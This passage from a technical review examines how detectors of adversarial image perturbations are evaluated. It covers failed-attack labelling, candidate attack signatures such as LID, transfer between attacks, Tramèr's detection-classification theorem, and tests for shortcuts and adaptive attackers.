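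Joe and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the original labels on failed attacks. First, the failed attacks' points are not close to a wrong class and don't form a group of their own, so labelling them adversarial would make it harder to group the successful attacks together. Second, keeping the original labels teaches the network that a small change to an image should not move its point far. Neither reason concerns dataset artefacts, although the second should discourage the network from reacting to a brightened border alone.

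Their definition of success is stricter than usual. An attack succeeds only if the image lands within the threshold distance of a wrong class's centre, so it fools the classifier and avoids the detector. An image that is closest to a wrong centre but outside the threshold counts as a failure, even though the classifier gets it wrong. Some of their "failures" are therefore successful attacks in the usual sense, and training pulls them back towards the correct class.

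Because the attack runs again after each update, the mix of successes and failures changes as the network improves. Joe and colleagues were concerned that successes would become too rare to have much effect on training, for example one for every 100 other images. They averaged the training objective separately over the successes and over everything else, then added the two averages. This keeps rare successes influential, but failures share an average with the clean images, so if only 1% of attacks failed, those failures would still have very little influence.

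Their ablation, a comparison with part of the method removed, doesn't isolate the effect of the failures. In the simpler version, they gave every attacked image its original label, including the successful ones. They then attacked both versions with full knowledge of the detector and measured how often an attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. In the worst of the ten settings for each dataset, the figures were:

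| | Full method | All attacked images given their original labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 94% |

The separate label for successful attacks seems to help in these worst cases, but not everywhere. When the attacker could change at most 25 pixels of an MNIST image and accepted any wrong answer, the attack beat the full method 45% of the time and the simpler version 12%. Both versions give failed attacks their original labels, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that choice.

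A direct test would be to train the same detector three times on the same clean images and successful attacks, with the failed attacks labelled as positives, left out, or labelled as negatives. The test would then measure how much each version relies on background brightness. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison and traced the difference to background brightness.

The evidence is therefore indirect. The closest evidence is that Wang and colleagues' detector learned to let through most noisy and compressed images. But those images don't carry the traces of attack software, so it remains untested whether failed attacks would teach a detector to ignore those traces as well.

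## Whether attacks share a general signature

The argument for using failed attacks as negatives is that the detector must then respond to whatever makes an input fool the classifier. This assumes that successful attacks have something detectable in common. If they share only the classifier's mistake, better negatives will remove shortcuts without giving the detector anything to learn in their place.

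### What would count as a general signature

A general signature is a property that successful attacks share, whichever method produced them and whichever dataset they started from, and that harmless changes lack. Random noise and failed attacks count as harmless here, as long as the classifier still gives the right answer. Evidence offered for a signature often fits something weaker:

- The trace of one algorithm is a pattern that a particular attack leaves, such as FGSM moving every pixel by exactly ε.
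- The trace of any perturbation is a sign that the image has changed at all, such as a brighter border or extra fine-grained texture.
- Unusualness means only that the input differs from ordinary clean data, as a badly lit photograph also would.

The four possibilities lead to different behaviour on inputs that most experiments leave out:

| The detector responds to | Successful attack, familiar method | Successful attack, new method | Failed attack, familiar method | Noisy image, answer still right | Odd but unaltered image, answer right |
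|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trace of one algorithm | flag | pass | flag | pass | pass |
| the trace of any perturbation | flag | flag | flag | flag | pass |
| unusualness | usually flag | varies | varies | varies | flag |
| a general signature | flag | flag | pass | pass | pass |

By definition, all successful attacks make the classifier give a wrong answer. A detector doesn't have the right answer to compare against, so a useful shared signature has to be measurable from the input and the classifier alone.

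Showing that the property isn't general also takes less evidence than showing that it is. One attack method that lacks the property and still reliably fools the classifier is enough, whereas after success against any number of methods, the next one might still lack the property.

### The case for high dimensionality

The best-developed candidate for a general signature is high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a neighbour-based measure. Ma and colleagues expected attacks in general to raise it. They tested their detector on five attacks on each of three datasets. Its AUROC was 0.922 to 0.998 on MNIST, 0.876 to 0.997 on SVHN, and at least 0.824 on CIFAR-10.

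Those scores come from detectors trained and tested on the same attack, so each detector could have learned a different pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore also trained on the fast gradient attack alone, the simplest of the five, and tested on all of them. They did the same with the density and uncertainty measurements that Feinman and colleagues had introduced. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Measurement | Fast gradient (used in training) | BIM, stopped at the first error | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner |
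|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.649 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
| Uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.913 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

The LID detector did better on three of the four unfamiliar attacks than on the attack it was trained on. The attacks differ a lot in design, and LID scored above 0.75 on every one, which is what a rule flagging every altered image would have scored. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

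This is good evidence that the detector isn't just recognising the trace of one algorithm, and fair evidence that it isn't just recognising that an input has been perturbed. It is weaker evidence about failed attacks, which the researchers labelled as positives. They ran the attacks with default settings and left variations, such as attacks tuned for high confidence, to later work.

On CIFAR-10, LID separated attacked images from others only in the later layers, and most clearly in the final layer, which outputs the class probabilities. Part of the signal may therefore be the low confidence of attacks that barely succeed. An attacker can avoid that low confidence, so this part of the signal would not be shared by all attacks.

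### Transfer between attacks

Metzen and colleagues tested transfer with a trained network instead of a chosen measurement. They used ten ImageNet classes and trained one detector for each of five attacks. The figures below are accuracies on test sets that were half clean and half attacked, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (L∞) | BIM (L2) | DeepFool (L2) | DeepFool (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
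| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| BIM (L∞) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BIM (L2) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on the L∞ form of DeepFool was right at least 81% of the time on every attack. The one trained on FGSM did well on the closely related BIM with an L∞ limit, but was right only 61% of the time on the L2 form of DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues concluded that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

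On CIFAR-10 the pattern was partly reversed. Detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly, while those trained on BIM did relatively well on DeepFool. The CIFAR-10 detectors for DeepFool were attached to a later layer than the others, which may have contributed.

Transfer between perturbation budgets was also uneven. A detector trained on small perturbations caught larger ones from the same attack, but a detector trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. This could happen if the detectors learned a general signature of attacks, or if they learned only a trace of perturbation that grows with the budget. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all its negatives were unaltered images.

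Metzen and colleagues explained transfer between attacks without assuming a general signature. Many different perturbations would fool the classifier on a given image. In their view, a detector trained on one attack also works on another if both attacks select among those perturbations in a consistent way. They suggested that attacks that selected more randomly would be harder to detect. On this account, the detector learns regularities in how a family of algorithms selects perturbations, and an attacker could use an algorithm that lacks them.

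Other attacks soon proved harder to detect. Metzen's detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but Carlini and Wagner tested it on their own attack in 2017, and the best version they could train caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. Treated as a yes/no rule, this version has an AUROC of about 0.77. They don't make clear which attack they trained it on. If it was their own, the drop shows that a stronger attack leaves less to detect, rather than a failure to transfer.

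A second detector from the same survey picked up a property that an older attack's images had and a newer attack's images mostly lacked. Li and Li had applied principal component analysis to the classifier's inner layers, and the first stage of their detector caught 80% of the older attack's ImageNet examples with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detector on their own attack, the first stage caught 62% of examples on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40%. Treated as yes/no rules, these results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.58.

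LID also transferred much less well in a 2019 experiment by Nakka and Salzmann, who attacked their prototype-based classifier. The table compares an LID detector trained on FGSM with one trained on the Carlini and Wagner attack itself:

| Dataset | Trained and tested on FGSM | Trained on FGSM, tested on Carlini and Wagner | Trained and tested on Carlini and Wagner | Success rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack |
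|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.912 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 3.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.939 | 0.650 | 0.708 | 66.78% |
| SVHN | 0.993 | 0.752 | 0.914 | 86.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.661 | 0.932 | 99.99% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are better evidence than the largest fall, from 0.912 to 0.291 on MNIST, because the attack rarely worked on MNIST and even a detector trained on it did poorly there. On CIFAR-10 the attack almost always succeeded, and a detector trained on it scored 0.932, so LID did carry information about those images. The detector trained on FGSM had learned to use LID in a way that missed most of that information.

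Ma and colleagues had reported 0.933 for nearly the same test on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier. Nakka and Salzmann built their classifier on the same base network, so the difference probably comes from the prototype layer or from how they trained the detector. Either way, the transfer Ma and colleagues observed did not depend only on the attacks.

Nakka and Salzmann's own detector transferred far better. Trained on BIM, it scored at least 0.869 on every attack on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.976 on MNIST. It compares the input with the predicted class, which is close to checking directly whether the prediction is wrong. An attacker with access to the whole system still fooled it every time on MNIST before Nakka and Salzmann retrained it against such attacks.

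### Measurements that change direction

In Ma and colleagues' transfer test, the uncertainty detector had an AUROC of 0.027. This is more informative than a score near 0.5 because it means the detector ranked nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than the clean and noisy ones. When they trained the uncertainty detector on the 50-step version of BIM instead, its AUROC was 0.973. Uncertainty therefore separates both attacks from harmless images, but in opposite directions.

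This happens because the attacks move images different distances past the class boundary. If an image is just past the boundary, switching off some of the classifier's units can easily return it to its original label, so its uncertainty is high. Fifty steps of BIM move an image far into the wrong class, where the predicted label is even more stable than for a clean image.

A detector could flag both very high and very low uncertainty, but an attacker could then aim for the normal range between them. If uncertainty falls gradually from high to low as the attack continues, it must pass through that range. An attack that stopped there would fool the classifier while keeping its uncertainty normal.

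Even so, uncertainty held up best of the measurements in Carlini and Wagner's survey. A detector based on it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with under 1% false positives, and 75% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's own attack. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the examples from their attack, although they had expected CIFAR-10 to be harder. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep uncertainty low enough to evade it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this required perturbations about five times larger, but they were still too small to see.

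Carlini and Wagner also found that 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 images had a higher density than their originals, although attacked images should have low density. By this measure, the attack usually made an image look more typical, so a search for unusual images would tend to pass the attacked version and flag the original.

Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.914 for density against the same attack on CIFAR-10, using a different classifier and a density setting tuned to the data. The two results may be compatible. Ma and colleagues' detector was a logistic regression, which can learn to flag either high or low density, so the AUROC doesn't show whether attacked images had higher or lower density. If that differs between classifiers, a detector based on density can work well for each one without density being a general signature of attacks.

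### The dispute over intrinsic properties

Carlini and Wagner surveyed ten detectors from seven papers. All ten failed against an attacker who knew about the detector, and six did much worse than their designers had believed even against an attacker who didn't. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there are "no known intrinsic properties" that set adversarial examples apart from ordinary images.

Detectors that did well on one dataset often did poorly on another. Grosse's and Gong's detectors caught nearly all attacks on MNIST but did only slightly better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of attack on both datasets, so an unfamiliar attack method can't explain the drop. On MNIST, both detectors also caught targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones. They may have done this by detecting brightened pixels in the black border, which both kinds of attack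 can produce, rather than by learning a general signature of attacks.

If an attacker can fool the classifier while keeping a property such as LID or density at a normal level, successful attacks don't need an abnormal level of it. Evasion therefore shows that each property they tested is "not intrinsic" to attacks. Extending that conclusion to untested properties generalises from ten failures, and the phrase "no known" reflects this limit.

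Some of their negative evidence is weaker. They compared clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The test found no difference, even with sets of 10,000 images, and they argued that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. But the uncertainty measurement detected 95% of the attacks on the same dataset, so the test missed a real difference.

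Carlini and Wagner also disagree with Ma and colleagues less than the wording suggests. Ma and colleagues said their work characterised attacked inputs and offered a proof of concept for detection, and they used standard attacks at default settings. Carlini and Wagner asked which properties remain when an attacker can choose any input that fools the classifier. A property can be common in the outputs of existing attack software even if an attacker could avoid it. They did find that removing a property can require a larger change to the input. Evading the density detector on MNIST raised the average L2 distance from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the change.

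### Recent candidates

A detector from 2026 shows why the definition has to mention harmless changes. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, computes one number from the image and never runs the classifier. The number is

T(x) = gradient energy of x / sum of squared pixel values of x

Corbino uses a numerical scheme called a mimetic operator to compute gradient energy, a weighted sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A clean photograph has most of its gradient energy at the edges of objects, while FGSM and PGD add fine-grained variation everywhere.

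Corbino tested the detector on a photograph of peppers, using FGSM and PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255. Both attacks fooled the classifier. FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on the version of the operator, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum change left T within about 1% of its clean value. The detector therefore responds specifically to fine-grained change.

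The missing control is random noise. Corbino describes the attacks' patterns as nearly random signs at each pixel. If each pixel moved up or down by ε at random, about half of all neighbouring pairs would move in the same direction, leaving their difference unchanged, and the rest would move in opposite directions, changing it by 2ε. On average, this would add 2ε² to the squared difference between neighbours. An attack adds the same amount if its signs at neighbouring pixels are equally unrelated. By this reasoning, harmless noise would raise T about as much as FGSM does.

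Even with that control, T couldn't be a fully general signature, because the same image can fool one classifier and not another, but T is the same for both. One photograph also can't show how much T varies between clean images. PGD only doubled T, and a sharp picture of gravel may well have more than twice the gradient energy of a blurred portrait.

EleutherAI, a research group, found that whether a candidate signature works can also depend on how the classifier was trained. In an exploratory experiment, it measured how unusual an image's activations were by their distance from the average for trusted images, adjusted for normal variation in each direction. This measure detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a robust classifier, which was trained to resist attacks. A related method, based on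 estimates of how parts of the activations affect the output, did marginally better than chance on the robust classifier.

Failed attacks could account for some of the drop, since attacks on a robust classifier fail more often. If 40% of attacks succeeded and the test counted every attack as a positive, a detector that perfectly identified the successful ones would score 0.70. That is still well above chance, so the abnormal activations probably became weaker or disappeared. They would then be a feature of how ordinary classifiers go wrong, not of attacks in general.

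The most promising recent results come from Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method asks whether the classifier processes an input in the same way as trusted ones:

1. Make many small random changes to the classifier's parameters, keeping them close to their trained values.
2. After each change, record the loss on the test input, treating the classifier's original answer as correct.
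3. Record the losses on a set of trusted images in the same way.
4. Flag the test input if its losses don't rise and fall together with those of the trusted images.

If a classifier recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its ability to recognise wings should raise the loss on both. The classifier may label an attacked image "aeroplane" because of other features, in which case the losses on that image should follow a different pattern.

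On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square, an attack that works without gradients, and 0.880 for FGSM. The detector used no attacked images in training, so it can't have learned the trace of one algorithm. It was also better at detecting PGD than FGSM, whereas Corbino's pixel measurement responded more to FGSM. That is what one would expect if it tracks the classifier's behaviour more than the size of the visible pattern. (If the test counted failed attacks as positives, FGSM's failures could have lowered its score as well.)

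Lyons Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The adversarial test used a version of the method that needs all the test inputs at once, and the test's negatives included no noisy images or failed attacks. A modified version also detects images from other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.939 for those least like CIFAR-10, so the method may be a good detector of unusual processing in general. In one visualisation, attacked images and images from another dataset formed separate clusters, which suggests that the measurements contain enough information to tell them apart.

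### Why a perfect signature would be a breakthrough

A theorem in Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, limits how good any signature can be without a major advance in classification. It applies to systems that either name a class or reject the input. Such a system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within ε. If the system fails on a share β of images at distance ε, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects and fails on at most a share β at distance ε/2.

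The construction works as follows on an image x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2:

1. Run the system on x′. If it names a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and give that image's label.

If the system is robust on x, the search always finds an image the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the answer is right.

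Under this definition, rejecting a failed attack doesn't count as an error. The theorem therefore covers even a detector that recognises every alteration up to ε. Such a detector would break the rule that harmless changes should pass, but it would be enough to build a robust classifier.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the share of images on which the system would be robust as at least 1 minus the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. He then compared that share with the best robust classifier known at the time, tested at half the distance. In 12 of the 14 cases, the published results implied a better classifier than anyone had built. Four of them are:

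| Detector | Dataset and distance | Robust accuracy implied at half the distance | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, and the likelier explanation for their results is that they tested attacks far from the worst possible. Raghuram and colleagues reported strong detection on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, which can't be true for all attacks. That distance is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace it with a genuine digit of a different class.

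The theorem doesn't prove that such results are false. The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real neural network, so the theorem's classifier is impractical. Tramèr argues that this slowness probably doesn't make the results easier to believe, because known limits on robust classification seem to come from a shortage of data rather than computation, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector used. He acknowledges that this is unsettled. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification, and with it robust detection, should be possible in principle.

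The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, because the proof adds two steps of ε/2. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, a small sticker that an attacker places in the scene, doesn't obey it, so the result doesn't extend to patches. The comparison also requires error rates at a particular threshold, so an AUROC alone isn't enough.

The theorem concerns every possible attack within ε, so a property that most existing attack software produces could support a useful detector without implying anything surprising about classification. The theorem gives reason to doubt very high detection rates that researchers present as holding against any attacker.

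## Tests that show what a detector has learned

A detector can reach a near-perfect AUROC by relying on an artefact, so finding out what it has learned takes evidence beyond the score. Seven tests each provide some of that evidence, and most need only the trained detector, the target classifier and some altered images.

### Compare it with a trivial rule

One test compares the detector's AUROC with that of a measurement that has no access to the classifier, using the detector's own test images for both. The measurement could be the average brightness of an MNIST image's border or, for photographs, the average difference between neighbouring pixels (roughness).

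If the trivial rule scores as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that it learned anything better, though it may have, since different rules can fit the same labels. If the trivial rule scores much worse, the detector must be using something else, which could be another artefact.

Ko and Lim tested their detector only on MNIST, where a threshold on the border pixels may well achieve a higher AUROC for FGSM than their detector does. Their detector receives saliency maps rather than pixels, so it probably isn't measuring the border, but an MNIST score can't show what it uses instead.

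Choosing the trivial rule takes some knowledge of the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a more automatic option from Dagaev and colleagues, who train a network with very little capacity and treat whatever it learns as probably spurious. This works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended features, and the survey notes that models sometimes learn shortcuts that aren't easier.

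Comparing detection rates attack by attack can also help show what a detector has learned. On CIFAR-10, the feature-squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM images, but every successful image from the L2 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The FGSM perturbations were between two and three times larger by L2 distance. A roughness threshold would probably catch the larger changes more easily, so feature squeezing doesn't seem to be acting as one. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing undoes small changes better than large ones.

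### Remove the suspected artefact, then add it

A trivial rule shows what a detector could be using. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the artefact and leave everything else alone. On MNIST:

1. Collect attacked images that fool the classifier and that the detector flags.
2. Set their normally black background pixels back to 0.
3. Run the classifier again and keep only the images it still gets wrong.
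4. Compare the detector's scores on those images before and after the change.
5. Copy the background changes onto clean digits, keep the digits that the classifier still gets right, and compare scores again.

Step 3 matters because the background can be part of the attack. Eykholt and colleagues found that removing background changes often restored the correct label. When that happens, the detector's score should fall. But if the classifier still mislabels the image and the detector no longer flags it, the detection depended on the background. Step 5 checks whether the background alone is enough to trigger the detector.

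Removing an artefact from attacked images and adding it to clean ones can give different results. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for either a bright border or a rough digit. Resetting the border of an attacked image might not stop the alarm, because the digit is still rough. Adding a bright border to a clean digit would trigger the alarm and reveal the shortcut.

Researchers have used such tests outside image classification. The survey describes how Chettri checked detectors of fake voice recordings by adding or removing audio artefacts unrelated to whether a recording was genuine, and measuring how performance changed. Sturm similarly tested systems that analyse music by slightly equalising the recordings and cropping irrelevant parts of them.

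For photographs, which have no fixed black border to reset, a method in the survey removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and ranks the bands by their effect on the model's loss. Using it on an attack detector again requires checking that the image still fools the classifier, since removing fine detail can undo the attack.

The edit itself can also leave a trace. Setting MNIST background pixels to 0 restores their original value, but filtering a photograph may produce an image unlike both the clean and the attacked ones. Applying the same filter to clean images shows how much the detector reacts to the filtering.

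If neither half changes the detector's behaviour, the detector probably doesn't rely on that artefact. It may still rely on artefacts that nobody tested.

### Score each kind of input separately

A researcher should report the detector's alarm rate separately for ordinary clean inputs, natural errors, failed attacks and successful attacks. The most informative comparison is between successful and failed attacks made by the same algorithm with the same budget. A detector that responds to the alteration to the input will flag both at about the same rate, while one that responds to the model's wrong answers will flag mostly the successful attacks.

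Xu and colleagues published figures that make part of this comparison possible for two detectors. They set feature squeezing to the same false positive rate as MagNet, which relies on a network trained to reconstruct clean images. They then gave each detector's alarm rate on all attacked images and on successful ones alone. On MNIST, the percentages fit a test set of 433 successes and 65 failures, and subtracting gives the alarms on failures:

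| Detector | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | Clean images flagged | AUROC, successes against clean | AUROC, successes against failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 78.75% | 3 of 65 | 0.40% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| MagNet | 95.61% | 43 of 65 | 0.40% | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The AUROCs treat each detector as a yes/no rule. MagNet is ahead when the negatives are clean images but far behind when they are failed attacks. It flagged about two-thirds of the attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so much of its advantage seems to come from detecting that an image has changed. Kalaria and colleagues' finding that MagNet also reacts somewhat to harmless noise is consistent with this.

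Some of the gap could come from the mix of attacks, since the failures and the successes came mostly from different algorithms. MagNet might detect JSMA and FGSM images more easily, and these make up most of the failures. Comparing successes and failures within each attack would show whether this is the case, but some attacks left too few failures to compare.

Small samples make the rates imprecise even when the budgets match. With 65 failures, the margin of error on MagNet's rate is about 11 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take up to about 385 failures.

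### Keep related images together, and shuffle the labels

A detector can also score well by recognising images it has already seen. An attacked image looks almost the same as its original, so a random split will often put one in the training data and the other in the test data. Steinberg and Munro prevented this by keeping each original and its attacked copy on the same side of the split. They trained on 90% of the data, tested on the other 10%, and repeated the experiment 100 times with a new split each time.

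This precaution matters most when successes are compared with failures. If a researcher makes ten attacked copies of every digit image from different random starting points, an easily attacked image may give ten successes and a difficult one ten failures. When the copies are split at random 90/10 into training and test sets, each test copy has about eight other copies of the same image in the training set, usually with the same label. The detector can then recognise the image and repeat its label without learning anything about attacks.

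The clean and attacked versions of each digit have opposite labels, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, recognising the digit could raise or lower the detector's score. Keeping both versions in the same set removes this uncertainty.

Ko and Lim's evaluation had a different imbalance. They attacked all 70,000 MNIST images and kept the successes as positives, but took their clean negatives only from the 10,000 test images. The target classifier had been trained on the other 60,000 images, and the detector on their saliency maps. Most positives therefore probably came from images used in training, while none of the negatives did. This might have helped or hurt the detector. Attacking only the test images would have avoided this imbalance.

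Shuffling the labels can expose leaks between the training and test data. The researcher gives each original image a random label, applies it to every version of that image, and repeats the splitting, training and testing. The labels are now unrelated to the images, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher score means that information about the test images has reached the detector, for example because copies of one digit are in both the training and test sets. With 500 unrelated test images under each label, chance typically moves the AUROC by about 0.02, so several shuffles are more reliable than one.

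All versions of an image must have the same label, because otherwise the leaked copies would carry unrelated labels and the leak would go undetected. A second run that shuffles every label separately can catch a different mistake, such as using the test labels to choose the detector's inputs.

A detector that relies on MNIST's black border would pass both runs, because shuffling breaks the link between the border and the label just as it breaks any genuine link. A score near 0.5 therefore rules out leakage of the kinds tested but doesn't show that the detector avoids shortcuts.

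### Apply harmless changes

The images a deployed detector receives differ from benchmark images in ordinary ways, such as compression, lighting or the camera. To check whether the detector mistakes these differences for attacks, a tester can set the alarm threshold on clean images, apply a harmless change to new clean images, and count the alarms among those the classifier still gets right. Resetting the threshold afterwards, the remedy Yun and colleagues used, would hide the problem.

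The changes should include some that affect the suspected artefact. Slightly rotating an MNIST digit leaves its border black, so the border rule would pass that test. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 would make the rule flag every image.

Testing a detector on one kind of image change gives little evidence about how it handles others. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a check with CIFAR-C, a benchmark of CIFAR images altered by corruptions such as noise, blur, snow, fog, brightness changes and compression. For this check, it reports results only for Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 0.99. These results support a claim about noise but not the paper's broader conclusion that the detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks.

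Newly collected images are a harder test, because nobody chose how they would differ. *USAD* (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection; Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. The method compares a batch of incoming images, rather than a single image, with a reference set of clean ones and tests whether both could have come from the same source.

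The method combines two measurements of the classifier's features, the activations just before its output:

- Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features are spread in the batch and in the reference set.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image many times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets.

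The threshold is set by pooling the two sets of images, repeatedly reshuffling them into new groups and recomputing the difference between the groups each time. The test raises an alarm when the difference between the original sets is larger than about 95% of the reshuffled ones. This limits false alarms to 5% on clean batches from the same source as the reference set.

For the test with new photographs, Zhou and colleagues used reference sets of 100 images and batches of 50. They reported the two measurements separately:

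| | Covariance measurement | Variance measurement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 batches wrongly flagged | 7.77% | 9.75% |
| PGD batches flagged (ε = 4/255) | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC, PGD batches against CIFAR-10.1 batches | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| PGD batches flagged with CIFAR-10.1 false alarms held to 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |

False alarms stayed below 10% but exceeded the intended 5%, so the test did detect a slight difference in the new photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests for any difference in the measured quantities, and that harmless shifts can trigger it. However, the last row shows that attacked batches differed from the reference much more than the new photographs did, so a stricter threshold could separate the two almost perfectly.

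These figures don't measure accuracy on single images, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one across a batch. Suppose each image had a normally distributed score and attacks raised the mean score by 0.67 standard deviations. One attacked image would outscore one clean image about 68% of the time, an AUROC of 0.68. The average over 50 attacked images would exceed the average over 50 clean ones about 99.96% of the time, an AUROC of 0.9996.

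The attacked batches in this test also contained only attacked images. In another experiment, with a PGD budget of 8/255, the combined method flagged 65% of 50-image batches when a tenth of the images were attacked and 15% when a twentieth were. With one attacked image in 50, it flagged 5% of batches, no more than the false alarm rate it allows on clean batches. None of these tests separated failed attacks from successful ones, so they don't show whether the method responds to the classifier's wrong answers or to the alteration of the images.

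### Map where the detector looks

A researcher can also draw a saliency map for the detector itself. If the map is brightest in the corners of a digit image, where there is no handwriting, the detector may be relying on the border. To measure this, the researcher can calculate what share of the map's total value falls on the 65 pixels that are always black. Those pixels make up 8% of the image, so a share of 50% would be conspicuous. The survey lists a similar measure, from Szyc and colleagues, of how much of a model's attention falls inside a box drawn around the object.

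Such a map doesn't prove that the detector uses a shortcut, because it shows which parts of the image the detector is sensitive to but not which property of those parts matters. A detector that responds to the background could be picking up the pattern that fools the classifier rather than the average brightness. Similarly, a map that highlights the digit could come from a detector that measures the digit's roughness.

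Second, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the detector's output is a probability p, its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. The map for an alarm with p near 1 may therefore be almost blank, and rescaling it for display can make meaningless differences look important. A detector that applies a yes/no threshold to border brightness has zero gradient everywhere except at the threshold, so its map is blank even though it uses only the border.

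Lastly, a person has to decide whether the highlighted region is legitimate. The survey describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues of COVID-19 classifiers for lung images. Radiologists examined the maps and judged whether the models were focusing on spurious features, such as arrows, image borders and left or right body-side markers. The researchers then generated versions of the images with a different COVID-19 status to see which features changed. Resetting the highlighted region and checking the score would serve the same purpose for an attack detector.

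### Test an attacker who knows the detector

To call a detector secure, researchers have to test it against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to evade it. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences, although the designers of almost all of them had already run such tests. Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, concludes that the attack must be fitted to each defence.

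One failed attempt to evade a detector is weak evidence that the detector is secure. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty detector, it caught 60% of their images. A revised attack then evaded it almost every time.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their combined method against two informed attacks. With batches of 50, it flagged every batch from an adaptive version of PGD, but only 44.8% of batches from an adaptive version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. Testing with PGD alone would have made the method look much safer than it is.

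This test can't replace the comparison of successful and failed attacks. A perfect detector of alterations would be impossible to evade, because every attack has to alter the image, but it would also flag every failed attack and every harmlessly compressed photograph.

### Carlini and Wagner's recommendations

After examining ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner published five recommendations for anyone proposing a new one:

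- Use the strongest attacks known. FGSM and JSMA are acceptable as a first check but not as the only attacks.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector can't evade it.
- Report true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.
- Test on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 reasonable at the time and expected that harder datasets might become necessary.
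- Release the source code. They could not get it for seven of the ten detectors, even after contacting the researchers, and had to rebuild them.

Most of the papers they examined followed none of these. They want both error rates because accuracy can hide a large difference between detectors. On a test set where half the images are attacked, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and raises no false alarms is 60% accurate. So is one that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of clean images. The first could be useful, but the second would overwhelm an operator with false alarms.

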